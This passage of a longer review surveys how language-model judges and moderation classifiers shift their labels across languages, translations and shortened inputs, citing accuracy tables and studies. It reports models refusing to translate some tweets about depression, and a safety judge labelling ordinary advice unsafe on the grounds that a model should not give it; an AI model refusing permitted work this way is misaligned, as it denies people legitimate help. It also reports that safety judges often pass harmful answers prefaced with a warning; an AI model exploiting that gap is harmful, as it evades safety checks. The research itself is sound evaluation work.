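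Part of this problem may come from the cut-off. Jev gives each answer a probability of being correct, and Liu and colleagues count 50% or more as acceptance. They also report how often a correct answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one, which does not depend on the cut-off. By this measure Jev does as well in Tajik (96.0%) as in Arabic (95.7%), but its accuracy is lower in Tajik (87.1%) than in Arabic (90.7%). A higher cut-off for Tajik might reduce this difference. It would not be enough in Yoruba, where Jev scores only 86.6% on the measure that does not depend on the cut-off.

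GPT-6.1's verdicts are much steadier, although its accuracy also falls in Yoruba, from 97.3% to 93.1%. The study does not report how often verdicts change when the same input is run again, so some of the model's few changed verdicts may be ordinary variation between runs.

GPT-6.1 was highly consistent on exam questions but did less well in another test, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses in 47 language varieties. It matched human preferences 72.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for Jev and 74.7% for Qwen. The responses were not parallel across languages, so differences between languages could come from the responses themselves.

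### Safety verdicts

Developers also use language models to judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human annotators in ten languages. Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies, led by Singapore, put translated prompts about crime, privacy and other risks to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model judged whether the answers were acceptable.

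The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of the labels in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, apparently because of the warning.

These figures can't be used to rank the judge's ability across languages, because it saw different answers in each language even where the prompts were parallel. Different people also labelled each language, often with little cross-checking, and some labelled an item differently when they saw it again. Stricter annotators in Japan could explain part of the Japanese figure. Cantonese had a disagreement rate of at most 5%, but its test left out attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in the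 other non-English languages.

Even a perfect translation can need a different label from the original text. The Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe that copyright no longer did so. When a verdict depends on local law or custom, the analyst has to set the reference label for each place, and a judge that gives the same verdict for every place may be wrong for some of them.

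*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* translated the answers as well as the queries. GPT-4o mini answered 356 queries in English, and Google Translate produced the French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu versions. Of the queries, 300 asked for advice or decisions in matters such as credit and hiring, and 56 concerned violence and other overt harms. Six models then judged each answer on six criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the six languages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with raw agreement in brackets.

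| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refuse? | 0.86 (99.9%) | 0.92 (96%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.83 (98%) | 0.80 (93%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.80 (92%) | 0.81 (91%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.34 (92%) | 0.95 (98%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (89%) | 0.17 (58%) |

Gemini was most consistent on criteria that it could check against something visible in the text, such as a refusal or a warning. Its judgments varied more with the language when it assessed whether financial advice was safe, which takes more interpretation. The judges ran at their default temperatures and the study gives no repeat-run baseline, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

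The researchers also read a sample of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts on the advice queries. In one case, GPT-4o mini had predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini labeled the English answer safe but the Hindi translation unsafe, because a prediction alone could mislead. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict, so translation corrected an error in this case. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, and without reference labels, their agreement figures can't show whether the English or Hindi verdicts were better overall.

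The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-4o mini labeled all of its own advice answers safe in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the same answers unsafe, even in English, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. The two models applied different standards, and consistency is of little use until a developer decides which standard the judge should follow.

### Moderation classifiers

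Platforms that screen millions of messages often use smaller models trained only to label content as safe or unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested one of these, Llama Guard 4, on the translated queries. The model labeled 64% of the advice queries safe in English and 66–71% in French, Arabic and Farsi, but only 30% in Hindi and 32% in Telugu. Poor translations are an unlikely explanation because none of the six general-purpose judges showed a similar drop on the same text. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled 68% safe in English and 66% in Hindi.

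Llama Guard called 38% of the violent and other overtly harmful queries safe in Hindi, compared with 29% in English. The difference is only about six queries, but it gives no sign that the extra flags on advice in Hindi come with better detection of serious harm.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compared several classifiers on English prompts and Chinese translations. The next table shows F1 scores on the two prompt sets with reported results in both languages.

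| Classifier | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, Chinese | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 0.756 | 0.510 | 0.816 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.708 | 0.656 | 0.889 | 0.820 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.513 | 0.478 | 0.730 | 0.656 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 0.689 | 0.680 | 0.889 | 0.880 |
| OpenGuardrails | 0.791 | 0.848 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

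The loss in Chinese ranges from about 1 point for Qwen3Guard to more than 20 for NemoGuard, so a classifier's English score is a poor predictor of its Chinese score. NemoGuard beats Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat in English but falls far behind it in Chinese. Wang and Li develop OpenGuardrails themselves, so its high scores warrant more caution than those of the other classifiers.

The averages in the paper are less useful for comparing languages because the datasets differ between languages. PolyGuard averages 0.851 in English and 0.704 in Chinese, but its score drops by less than 2 points on the two datasets available in both languages. Most of the gap between the averages comes from a third Chinese dataset, XSTest, where PolyGuard scored 0.542 and for which there is no English result.

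Because F1 combines both kinds of error, a platform would still need the false-positive and false-negative rates for each language.

### Recommendations for multilingual judging

Researchers often don't compare a model judge with reference labels in the language being judged, though this is the most important check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that use model judges outside English or in several languages. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight papers included no direct check of the judge, and 15 used judges from only one model family.

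The review recommends four things:

- Validate the judge in every language in which it will be used.
- Have people label at least a subset of the items in low-resource languages, and report the statistical uncertainty.
- Check whether a simpler measure, such as comparison with a reference answer, works as well.
- Consider cultural and specialist knowledge separately from command of the language.

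An accompanying checklist asks researchers to report results for several judges and document who the human annotators were. Much of the evidence behind this advice concerns models from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-6.1's results suggest that the strongest judges now need less correction. Still, an English test cannot show whether a judge will perform on another language as it does on Albanian or as it does on Yoruba. A small human check also leaves much uncertainty. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%.

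The instructions can usually stay in English, at least for Jev. When Liu and colleagues translated them into the language of the content, accuracy on the exam answers changed by −0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to +0.04. For choosing between two responses, the interval for the change in accuracy was −1.16 to +0.37. Both results would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, although an average over many languages could hide a larger effect in one of them. Translating the instructions also made the inputs 14–39% longer.

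Jev's probabilities can help identify verdicts that need a second look. On the exam answers, verdicts with at least 90% confidence were correct 98.5% of the time but covered only 47% of the items. Sending roughly the least confident tenth of items to GPT-6.1 raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%. The same method brought no gain in choosing between responses, where GPT-6.1 was no better than Jev.

### Using disagreements to improve a judge

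If a judge reaches different verdicts on the same content, at least one is wrong, and the judge's reasons may help show which. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) builds a procedure on this idea. The judge translates an item into several languages, usually four, then gives a verdict and a reason for each version. If the verdicts differ, the software adds the verdicts and reasons to the prompt, and the judge tries again, up to three times.

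With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9% on a test of commonsense reasoning. Accuracy reached only 68.8% when the model reconsidered in one language, so some of the gain came from using other languages. Stronger models also improved on questions about cause and effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6% and GPT-4.1 from 82.8% to 85.4%.

Fu and Lu also report higher kappas, but the accuracy gains are better evidence because the kappas are difficult to reconcile with the accuracies. Before the procedure, GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of the items in a story-completion test correctly, so its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of the items on average. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29.

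The procedure also shows why consistency is a risky target. Beyond three rounds, the verdicts kept getting more consistent but became less accurate, so continuing until all languages agreed would have produced a worse judge.

The procedure does not change the model, so every new item needs the extra translations and verdicts. Fu and Lu suggest training a judge on the revised verdicts to avoid this extra work, but they have not tested it. Such training would need reference labels to filter out revisions that made a verdict worse, or the judge could learn to repeat the same mistake in every language.

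## Why translation changes labels

When a label changes after translation, the translation may be wrong, or the correct label may have changed. The model may also react to the style of translated text, understand the language poorly, or have a different threshold for applying the label in that language. The changed label alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, and the causes need different remedies, since a better translator won't help if the model barely understands Amharic.

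A study of emergency messages shows how hard the causes are to tell apart. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, selected 100 scenarios written by GPT-4o mini and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model. Llama 3.2 (2024), a small open model, rated their urgency on a six-level scale from Not Urgent to Critical. It rated one scenario, a gas leak in a residential area, as Critical in English and Indonesian, High in Spanish, Medium in Chinese, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic.

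Human ratings were broadly stable across translation. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. Most changes were between neighbouring grades, such as from Very Low to Low, but some were from Critical in English to Not Urgent in translation. Different people rated the English and translated versions of each scenario, so some of these changes may reflect the raters rather than the language.

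Llama often gave no usable grade. It graded at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages, and even in those, about half of the scenarios graded Medium in English became High. The study used a small model, a small translator, synthetic texts and eight raters who were not crisis staff, so it cannot show how a frontier model would perform. The researchers also translated the instructions, so the changes in grade may not come only from translating the scenarios.

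### Mistranslation

The simplest explanation, that the translation loses or alters a detail on which the label depends, does not seem to cover every case. The published Chinese version of the gas leak example uses *dàqì*, "atmosphere", instead of a word for gas, so Medium may be a fair grade for the mistranslated text. But the Marathi version keeps the gas leak, the residential area and the word "urgently", and Llama still graded it Low.

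Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much such errors matter on exam questions that DeepL had translated into European languages. Four language models marked the translation errors, and the researchers compared the accuracy of eight other models on questions with and without a marked error. They controlled for whether each model had answered the English question correctly and whether the English text itself was faulty. Having at least one marked error was associated with a drop in accuracy of 6 to 8 percentage points, or 6 to 11 points on questions that the model had answered correctly in English.

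GPT-5.2 marked errors in about 63% of the translated cases, which implies an overall loss of roughly 4 points. This estimate is approximate because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were (an F1 score of 0.55), and because difficult passages may be hard for both the translator and the answering model. The effect on labels could be larger or smaller than the effect on exam questions. In one error, the answer option "Wrong" in a French question about morality became "Faux", which means factually false. A label name in translated instructions could be mistranslated in the same way.

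Correcting the translation and running the model again gives more direct evidence. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered 1,194 exam questions in English and in two Spanish translations. With Microsoft's Azure Translator, it answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Spanish. Two experts found translation faults in 59 of these, and GPT-4 answered 34 of them correctly after the faults were corrected. One fault had turned the painter John Constable into "Juan Alguacil", a literal translation of his name. When GPT-4 had translated the questions itself, it answered 57 correctly in English but incorrectly in Spanish, and corrections fixed only about a quarter of those answers.

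These figures probably overstate the effect of the repairs. The published counts imply that 21 answers were wrong in English and correct in the Azure version, so some of the 69 losses may have come from ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning the faulty translations unchanged would have shown how many answers become correct without repairs.

A second translator is a cheaper control because it needs no experts. If a label changes with one translation but not the other, the label depends on the wording of the translation. If it changes with both, mistranslation is a less likely cause but still possible, because both translators can make the same mistake. For example, Azure and GPT-4 both translated "American multiplication table", an old expression for the rapid growth of the US population, word for word into Spanish, where the phrase doesn't have that meaning.

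Plaza and colleagues suggest translating the Spanish text back into English and running the model on the result. If the answer differs from the one for the original English, the translation is probably at fault. But this check can miss errors like the one in the same expression, because the Spanish phrase translates straight back into "American multiplication table". The English looks perfect, although a Spanish reader would not have understood the Spanish. Back-translation can also add errors of its own, and a good translator may silently repair a clumsy sentence. A clean back-translation is therefore weaker evidence than the judgment of a bilingual person who has read both versions.

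### When the correct label changes

A translation can preserve the facts but change the tone. A mild insult between friends may become vulgar, or a joke may become a plain statement. The model should then give a different label, and this change is not a classification error.

Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used six systems, including Google Translate and Claude Sonnet 4, to translate two sets of English tweets into Bengali and Greek. One set was labelled for severity of depression and the other for type of irony. Three language models labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers settled unclear cases and checked about 10% of the rest. Product reviews served as a less culturally sensitive comparison. The table gives the range over all systems, both languages and two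 ways of asking for a translation.

| Original label | Translations with the same label |
|---|---|
| Severe depression | 76–89% |
| No depression | 40–57% |
| Irony of the "other" type | 0–4% |
| Positive or negative review | 90–96% |
| Neutral review | 40–48% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation changes labels, mostly in culturally sensitive areas, and makes depression look more severe. Their experiment cannot show this because they do not report how the three models labelled the English originals. The original labels came from other annotators, so every disagreement between those annotators and the models counts as an effect of translation. At least 96% of the "other" irony appeared to be lost with all six systems in both languages, more likely because the models rarely use that category than because every system destroyed the irony. The "neutral" reviews are those with three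 stars, and many of them probably read as positive or negative in English too. In Xu and Hu's experiment, GPT-4o's depression grades were already too high on average in English. Labelling the English tweets with the same three models would have settled the matter and cost little.

The examples are better evidence that tone can change. When asked to translate from the perspective of a local person, a model turned "I feel uneasy" into "this is driving me crazy" and replaced "suicide" with "dark thoughts". Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 also refused to translate some tweets. About 60% of the depression tweets they refused were labeled "severe", so an analyst who drops untranslated texts may lose the cases that matter most.

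Even when the tone survives, readers in another country may judge the content differently. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) asked people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China whether 300 memes were hate speech. Each group read the captions in its own language, after native speakers had corrected the translations. American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators 63%. The majority labels of two countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, but those of the United States and India agreed on only 67%.

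Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with culture. When Bui and colleagues drew two groups of five annotations at random from all countries, the groups agreed on 79% of the memes, only 5 points more than the average pair of countries. They also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those countries. These people attributed 5% of the disagreements to language errors, 10% to ambiguity and about 85% to cultural differences. The last figure is probably too high, since people asked to explain a disagreement between two cultures tend to find a cultural reason, even when the disagreement arose by chance.

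Language errors explain little here, and communities can disagree about labels even without translation. *Hate Personified* (2024) describes an earlier dataset in which annotators from five countries labeled the same English posts differently.

Relabelling by two groups of human coders can separate a change in the text from a change in the standard. Bilingual coders who know the original codebook can label the translations to show whether the text still supports its original label. This is close to the check that Mischinger and colleagues made on translated forum posts. Coders from the target community can then label the same translations to show whether people there apply a different standard. Each result needs a human baseline from a second group of the same kind of coders.

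### The style of translated text

Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than text originally written in the same language. Linguists call this style translationese. It is usually subtle, but a computer can detect it easily. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell translated from original text using surface features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 87.5% in Pashto to 99.95% in Greek. In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was a strong sign of an original and *äußerst* ("extremely") a sign of a translation.

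Most of these texts were passages of about 2,000 tokens from parliamentary speeches, and a short comment contains far fewer clues. On a smaller collection of speeches by confirmed native speakers, accuracy fell to 97% in German and 89% in Spanish. The study also did not test whether the style affects labels. It plausibly could when the label depends on formality, irony or slang, but the style can be detectable without changing labels.

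Translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones, according to research cited in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), so a model that labels translated German letters well may do worse on letters that Germans wrote. Having a native speaker approve the translations does not solve this. In a small sample, Valentini and colleagues' German annotator marked none of the sentences written by Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated, although the classifier flagged 60% of the longer German passages that the model wrote without any translation step. Translated answers may therefore be a fairly realistic test for a model judge, since the chatbot answers it will grade can have a similar style.

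The best control is a set of texts written natively in the language. These texts have no English counterparts, so the analyst can't calculate a changed-label rate and has to compare the error rates of the native and translated texts, both measured against human labels. The two sets should be similar in topic, length and the share of each label. Otherwise, a difference in error rates may have nothing to do with style.

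Back-translation can also help test whether the style of translated text changes the labels. English text translated into German and back has been translated twice, but the model reads it in English. If its labels match those of the original English while the German labels differ, the style of translated text is an unlikely cause. The German version may still contain an error that was corrected in the translation back to English, so this test works best after a bilingual reader has checked the German.

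### Weaker ability in the language

A model may misunderstand a correct translation if it is in a language with little training text. Many of these languages also need more tokens for the same text. Llama's gas leak grades fit this explanation well. Ticona and Anastasopoulos separately tested how well the smallest Llama 3.2 model and a version of NLLB-200 translate texts about Covid-19. The scores below measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

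| Language | NLLB-200, from English | Llama 3.2, into English | Llama's grade for the gas leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.6 | 42.0 | High |
| Indonesian | 48.4 | 34.9 | Critical |
| Chinese | 33.5 | 13.1 | Medium |
| Marathi | 23.7 | 12.8 | Low |
| Amharic | 36.8 when translating the other way, 25.3 from English | 1.4 | Not Urgent |

Llama's grade is generally lower for languages it translates from less well, and it can hardly translate from Amharic at all. The translator's own scores do not show this pattern. Its Spanish score looks like a fault in the test, since the published Spanish version of the gas leak is fine. But the researchers chose this single scenario as an illustration, and they do not say whether the same size of Llama graded it.

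Researchers have also looked for the languages a model handles poorly by examining its internal representations. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and combining these lists gives one list for the whole sentence. If sentences in a language have lists similar to those of their English translations, the model has aligned that language well with English. One way to score alignment is to find the English sentence whose list is closest to each sentence's list and count how often it is the right translation.

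In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) calculated such scores for 44 languages in six open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models also sorted texts in each language into seven topics, with instructions in English. The correlation between a language's alignment with English and its F1 score on this task ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 across the models.

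These figures are optimistic because each model's figure comes from the best of 27 ways to measure alignment, chosen after seeing the results, and because the alignment and topic tests used the same kind of text. The highest correlation is also for a Ministral 3 model, which did far worse in Amharic than in other languages, and one such outlier can raise a correlation considerably. Alignment may still be a useful warning when an analyst has no labelled texts in a language. However, it cannot identify which labels are wrong, and the better versions of the measure require the model's internal numbers, so they cannot be used with closed models such as GPT-6.1.

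General weakness in a language cannot be the whole explanation either. If it were, the model's overall ability in the language would account for how much harder each item became. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested this on two benchmarks. After allowing for overall ability, 48% of the items in a maths test and 32% of those in a general knowledge test were significantly harder or easier than in English. Something particular to those items, such as a translation error or a cultural reference, must also have affected their difficulty.

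A stronger model is the most practical control. If it gives the translation the same label as the original, the translation probably kept the necessary information and the weaker model failed to use it. Another option is to use texts whose correct label cannot depend on culture. *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence pairs generated from logical templates with words such as "all", "some" and "no", so the label follows from the sentences' logical form.

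The idea is sound, but the models were too weak for the test to reveal much. With three equally common labels, guessing gives 33% accuracy, and several of the six models scored about that. Gemma-7B scored 17% in English, which suggests that it gave unreadable answers or systematically preferred a wrong label. The researchers list answer extraction and translation faults among the possible causes of differences between languages. They checked the translations with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but that score can stay high when "all" becomes "some", a change that alters the correct label in this test.

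### A shifted threshold

A model may understand a translation perfectly well and still need more evidence before it labels the text as positive. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates this from weaker understanding. Let H be the share of positive texts that the model labels positive and F the share of negative texts that it labels positive. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

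where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(50%) = 0. The value d′ measures how well the model separates positive from negative texts, and c measures how reluctant it is to give a positive label. The formulas assume that the evidence in both groups of texts follows bell curves of equal width.

The next table applies the formulas to the earlier translation example with 200 positive and 800 negative texts.

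| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 11.25% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Translation | 50% | 8.75% | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The model now has a higher threshold for applying the label, but it also separates the texts less well. A higher threshold alone would have reduced false positives to about 4%.

Xu and Hu attribute the lower recall of stigma in Chinese to a more cautious threshold. For Qwen3, their figures imply that the threshold (c) rose from about 0.84 to 1.01, but also that the model's ability to distinguish stigma from its absence (d′) fell from 1.9 to 1.7. Both changes seem to have lowered recall, although a difference of about five false positives would change that conclusion.

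If the model gives a probability or a graded score, the analyst can test whether the cut-off is the problem by choosing a new one on labelled texts in the target language and measuring accuracy on other texts. If accuracy recovers, the model's scores contained the necessary information and only the cut-off was wrong. Jev's results on exam answers in Tajik suggest this explanation.

A shifted threshold may be a fault that makes the model unreliable, because the same content should get the same label. A gas leak is just as urgent when it is reported in Amharic, and a depressed person needs just as much help when a program has translated their post. Alternatively, the model may have picked up a different social norm along with the language, just as the Chinese and American annotators judged the memes by different norms.

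Xu and Hu offer some evidence for the cultural reading. They gave the models questionnaires psychologists use to measure stigma, and both models mostly gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese on a five-point scale of how ashamed a person would feel about seeking psychological help. Xu and Hu leave open whether the shifts are harmful unreliability, meaningful cultural variation or both.

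A label can reflect a culture's norms and still be wrong. A model that has learned prejudice against mentally ill people may fail to label prejudice in an interview as stigma, which is a mistake under a codebook that defines stigma. The posts and interviews were translated from English, so Chinese norms about how people express distress are a poor guide to what their authors meant. Those norms would be more relevant to posts that Chinese speakers had written.

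The purpose of the label should determine which standard applies. A researcher who compares countries needs the same definition everywhere, while a moderator may want to know what local users find hateful. In the second case, the analyst can give the same texts and codebook to coders from that community. If their labels shift in the same direction as the model's and by a similar amount, the model's shift may be appropriate. If their labels stay close to the original ones, the shift is a model error.

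A label that translation does not change can be wrong for the same reason. GPT-4o matched the American labels for the memes more often than the Indian ones, even when the captions were in Hindi (70% against 65%). Across five models from 2024, five languages and two ways of presenting the memes, the American labels were the best match in 42 of 50 cases. An Indian platform that only checked whether labels stayed the same across languages could have mistaken this for robustness.

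## Reducing the input to a minimal form

Analysts can also cut an input down to a minimal form, such as a paper's title, a few words of a question or a list of labels. Many databases hold titles and abstracts but no full texts, so sometimes nothing else is available. Short inputs are also cheaper. In *LINEAGE*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B read only the titles and abstracts of about 121,000 AI papers to pick out those that propose a new method. Other researchers shorten inputs to find out what a model's labels depend on.

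As with the subject line of the kettle letter, an unchanged label may then be a guess that the remaining words do not support.

### Removing whole fields

Hida and colleagues tested which fields of a paper's record a model needs to screen it for a literature review. They drew 50 papers from each of two reviews, one on AI and human–computer interaction and one on games in education. Four models from 2024 and 2025 each screened both sets five times at temperature zero. For each paper, the model rated its agreement with two inclusion criteria from 1 to 7, and the paper counted as included only if both ratings were at least 5. The next table compares each combination of fields with the abstract alone.

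| Fields | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Abstract and keywords | +0.28 |
| Title and abstract | −0.06 |
| Title, abstract and keywords | −0.99 |
| Title and keywords | −5.55 |

Hida and colleagues report 95% intervals entirely within their margin of 2 points for the three combinations that include the abstract. They conclude that titles and keywords add nothing of practical value to an abstract. For title and keywords alone, the interval runs from −9.94 to −1.16, and they call the loss meaningful because it exceeds the margin. The data show that accuracy fell, but the interval includes losses of less than 2 points, so the drop may lie within the margin.

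The three equivalence results look too precise for a sample of this size. With 50 papers per review, one paper accounts for 2 points of each model's result, but the interval around −0.99 can extend only about 1 point in either direction if it stays within the margin. The methods section describes a bootstrap over the five runs in one place and over the papers in another. If the intervals reflect only the runs, they omit the variation due to which papers were sampled. The four models also screened the same 50 papers, so their results aren't independent.

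The accuracy figures also don't show whether the models missed relevant papers more often, which is the more serious error in screening. Even so, the advice to avoid automatic screening when most records lack an abstract seems sound.

An abstract is a minimal form of a paper. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) compared abstracts with full texts on 284 questions about medical treatments. Each model read the studies behind a published review and chose one of five labels for the treatment's effect: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Of the 24 models, most of the weakest did better with abstracts alone, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, gained 24.8 points. The best models usually did worse with abstracts. DeepSeek R1, for example, lost 4.8 points, or about 14 questions.

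Polzak and colleagues suggest that the weaker models can't process long inputs well. That is plausible, but HuatuoGPT's gain may also have other causes. It could accept only about 16,000 tokens, so the software fed it longer material in pieces and had it revise its answer after each one. Fewer than 60% of its answers in the main test were usable, and unusable answers counted as wrong. Shorter inputs may therefore have helped it follow the answer format without improving its judgement of the evidence.

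For the stronger models, the experiment probably understates the value of full texts. Only 114 of the 329 studies had a full text, so for the rest both versions contained the same abstract. The researchers had also discarded many candidate questions because the abstracts lacked the necessary figures, so the remaining questions were ones that suit abstracts.

Removing a field can also favour some kinds of text over others. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals on a British research assessment scale from 1 to 4. The models scored each article five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text. Using the full text raised the average score from 2.46 to 2.61 for GPT-OSS and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma.

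The increase varied by topic. Thelwall split the articles at the median difference between their two scores. For Gemma, the word "patients" appeared in 32% of the articles that did relatively well on their abstracts and in 22% of the others. Words about soil and crops were more common in the articles that did relatively well on their full texts. This can change how journals rank. Gemma put *Agronomy* below *Biomedicines* on abstracts (2.67 against 2.73) but above it on full texts (2.99 against 2.95). GPT-OSS kept these two journals in the same order, and its journal averages for the two inputs correlated at 0.99.

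An article's quality doesn't depend on which version the model reads. Scores from abstracts may be less accurate for individual articles, but those errors should largely cancel out over thousands of articles on one topic if the model treated all topics alike. At least one of the two inputs must therefore produce biased scores. Thelwall had no human scores for these articles, so the study can't show which one. An analyst who plans to label only abstracts should compare results by topic as well as overall.

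### Removing words one at a time

Input reduction searches for the shortest version of a text that still gets the same label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, proposed the method to find out which words a model needs. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole input x, and record its label y and the probability f(y | x) that it gives to that label.
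2. Calculate the importance of each word xᵢ as g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is the input without that word.
3. Remove the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the label is still y, return to step 2 with the shorter input. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

To find even shorter versions, the researchers also tried removing each of the five least important words and followed several of the resulting versions in parallel. They tested three models of the time, each trained for a single task. One answered questions about a paragraph, another about a picture, and the third judged whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or hypothesis, not the paragraph, picture or premise.

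After reduction, an average of 1.5 to 2.5 words remained. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly for questions about paragraphs and for sentence pairs, and rose for questions about pictures.

Feng and colleagues took 200 items per task that the model had got right, then showed the original items to one group of people and the reduced items to another. The group given the reduced items did much worse at the tasks.

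| Task | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 81% | 32% |
| Questions about a picture | 76% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs: implies | 76% | 28% |
| Sentence pairs: contradicts | 76% | 61% |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 55% | 53% |

The models' labels, by contrast, were all unchanged, because the search is designed to stop before the label changes. The experiment therefore shows that such nonsensical inputs exist for these models, but not how often ordinary shortening leaves the label unchanged. To measure that, an analyst would have to choose the words to remove without looking at the model's answers, for example at random.

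Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, because nothing in the models' training had lowered their confidence on inputs that make no sense. When the researchers trained the models further to spread their probabilities more evenly on reduced inputs, the average length of the fully reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The increases were smaller on the other two tasks.

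These models are far older than current language models and had no option like "unclear", so the figures are a poor estimate of what GPT-6.1 would do with a one-word letter. The method still works with any model that outputs the probabilities of its labels, but it can take many runs. The original researchers used a mathematical shortcut that needs access to the model's internal numbers. Without it, reducing the 51-word kettle letter to a single word would take up to 1,325 runs. Removing whole sentences instead would take at most 14 runs for the letter's subject line and four sentences, and the remaining text would be easier for a person to judge.

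### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline removes the same part from every item in a dataset and measures how well a model can still predict the labels. For sentence pairs, the usual version drops the premise. The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label, because the label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the partial-input baseline. The analyst chooses which part of the input to keep, reduces all the training and test items to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items and tests it on the reduced test items. On SNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs, the paper's model scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 88% with both sentences, compared with about 33% for guessing. The hypothesis-only score is so high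 because paid workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and they tended to use certain words when they had to contradict a premise.

A low score does not prove that a dataset has no such shortcuts. The 2019 study shows this with an artificial dataset in which each sentence carries a code word, such as A or B. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis mean "implies", while A and F mean "contradicts". Neither code word reveals the label by itself, so a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than guess, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either.

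Real data also contain shortcuts that a partial-input baseline misses. Adding the last noun of the premise to each SNLI hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these items, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The model correctly chose "contradicts", probably because children in front of cameras are usually smiling in the training data. A person would not draw that conclusion from the word "camera". Some of the other nouns may carry real information, so the 15% may not all be due to shortcuts.

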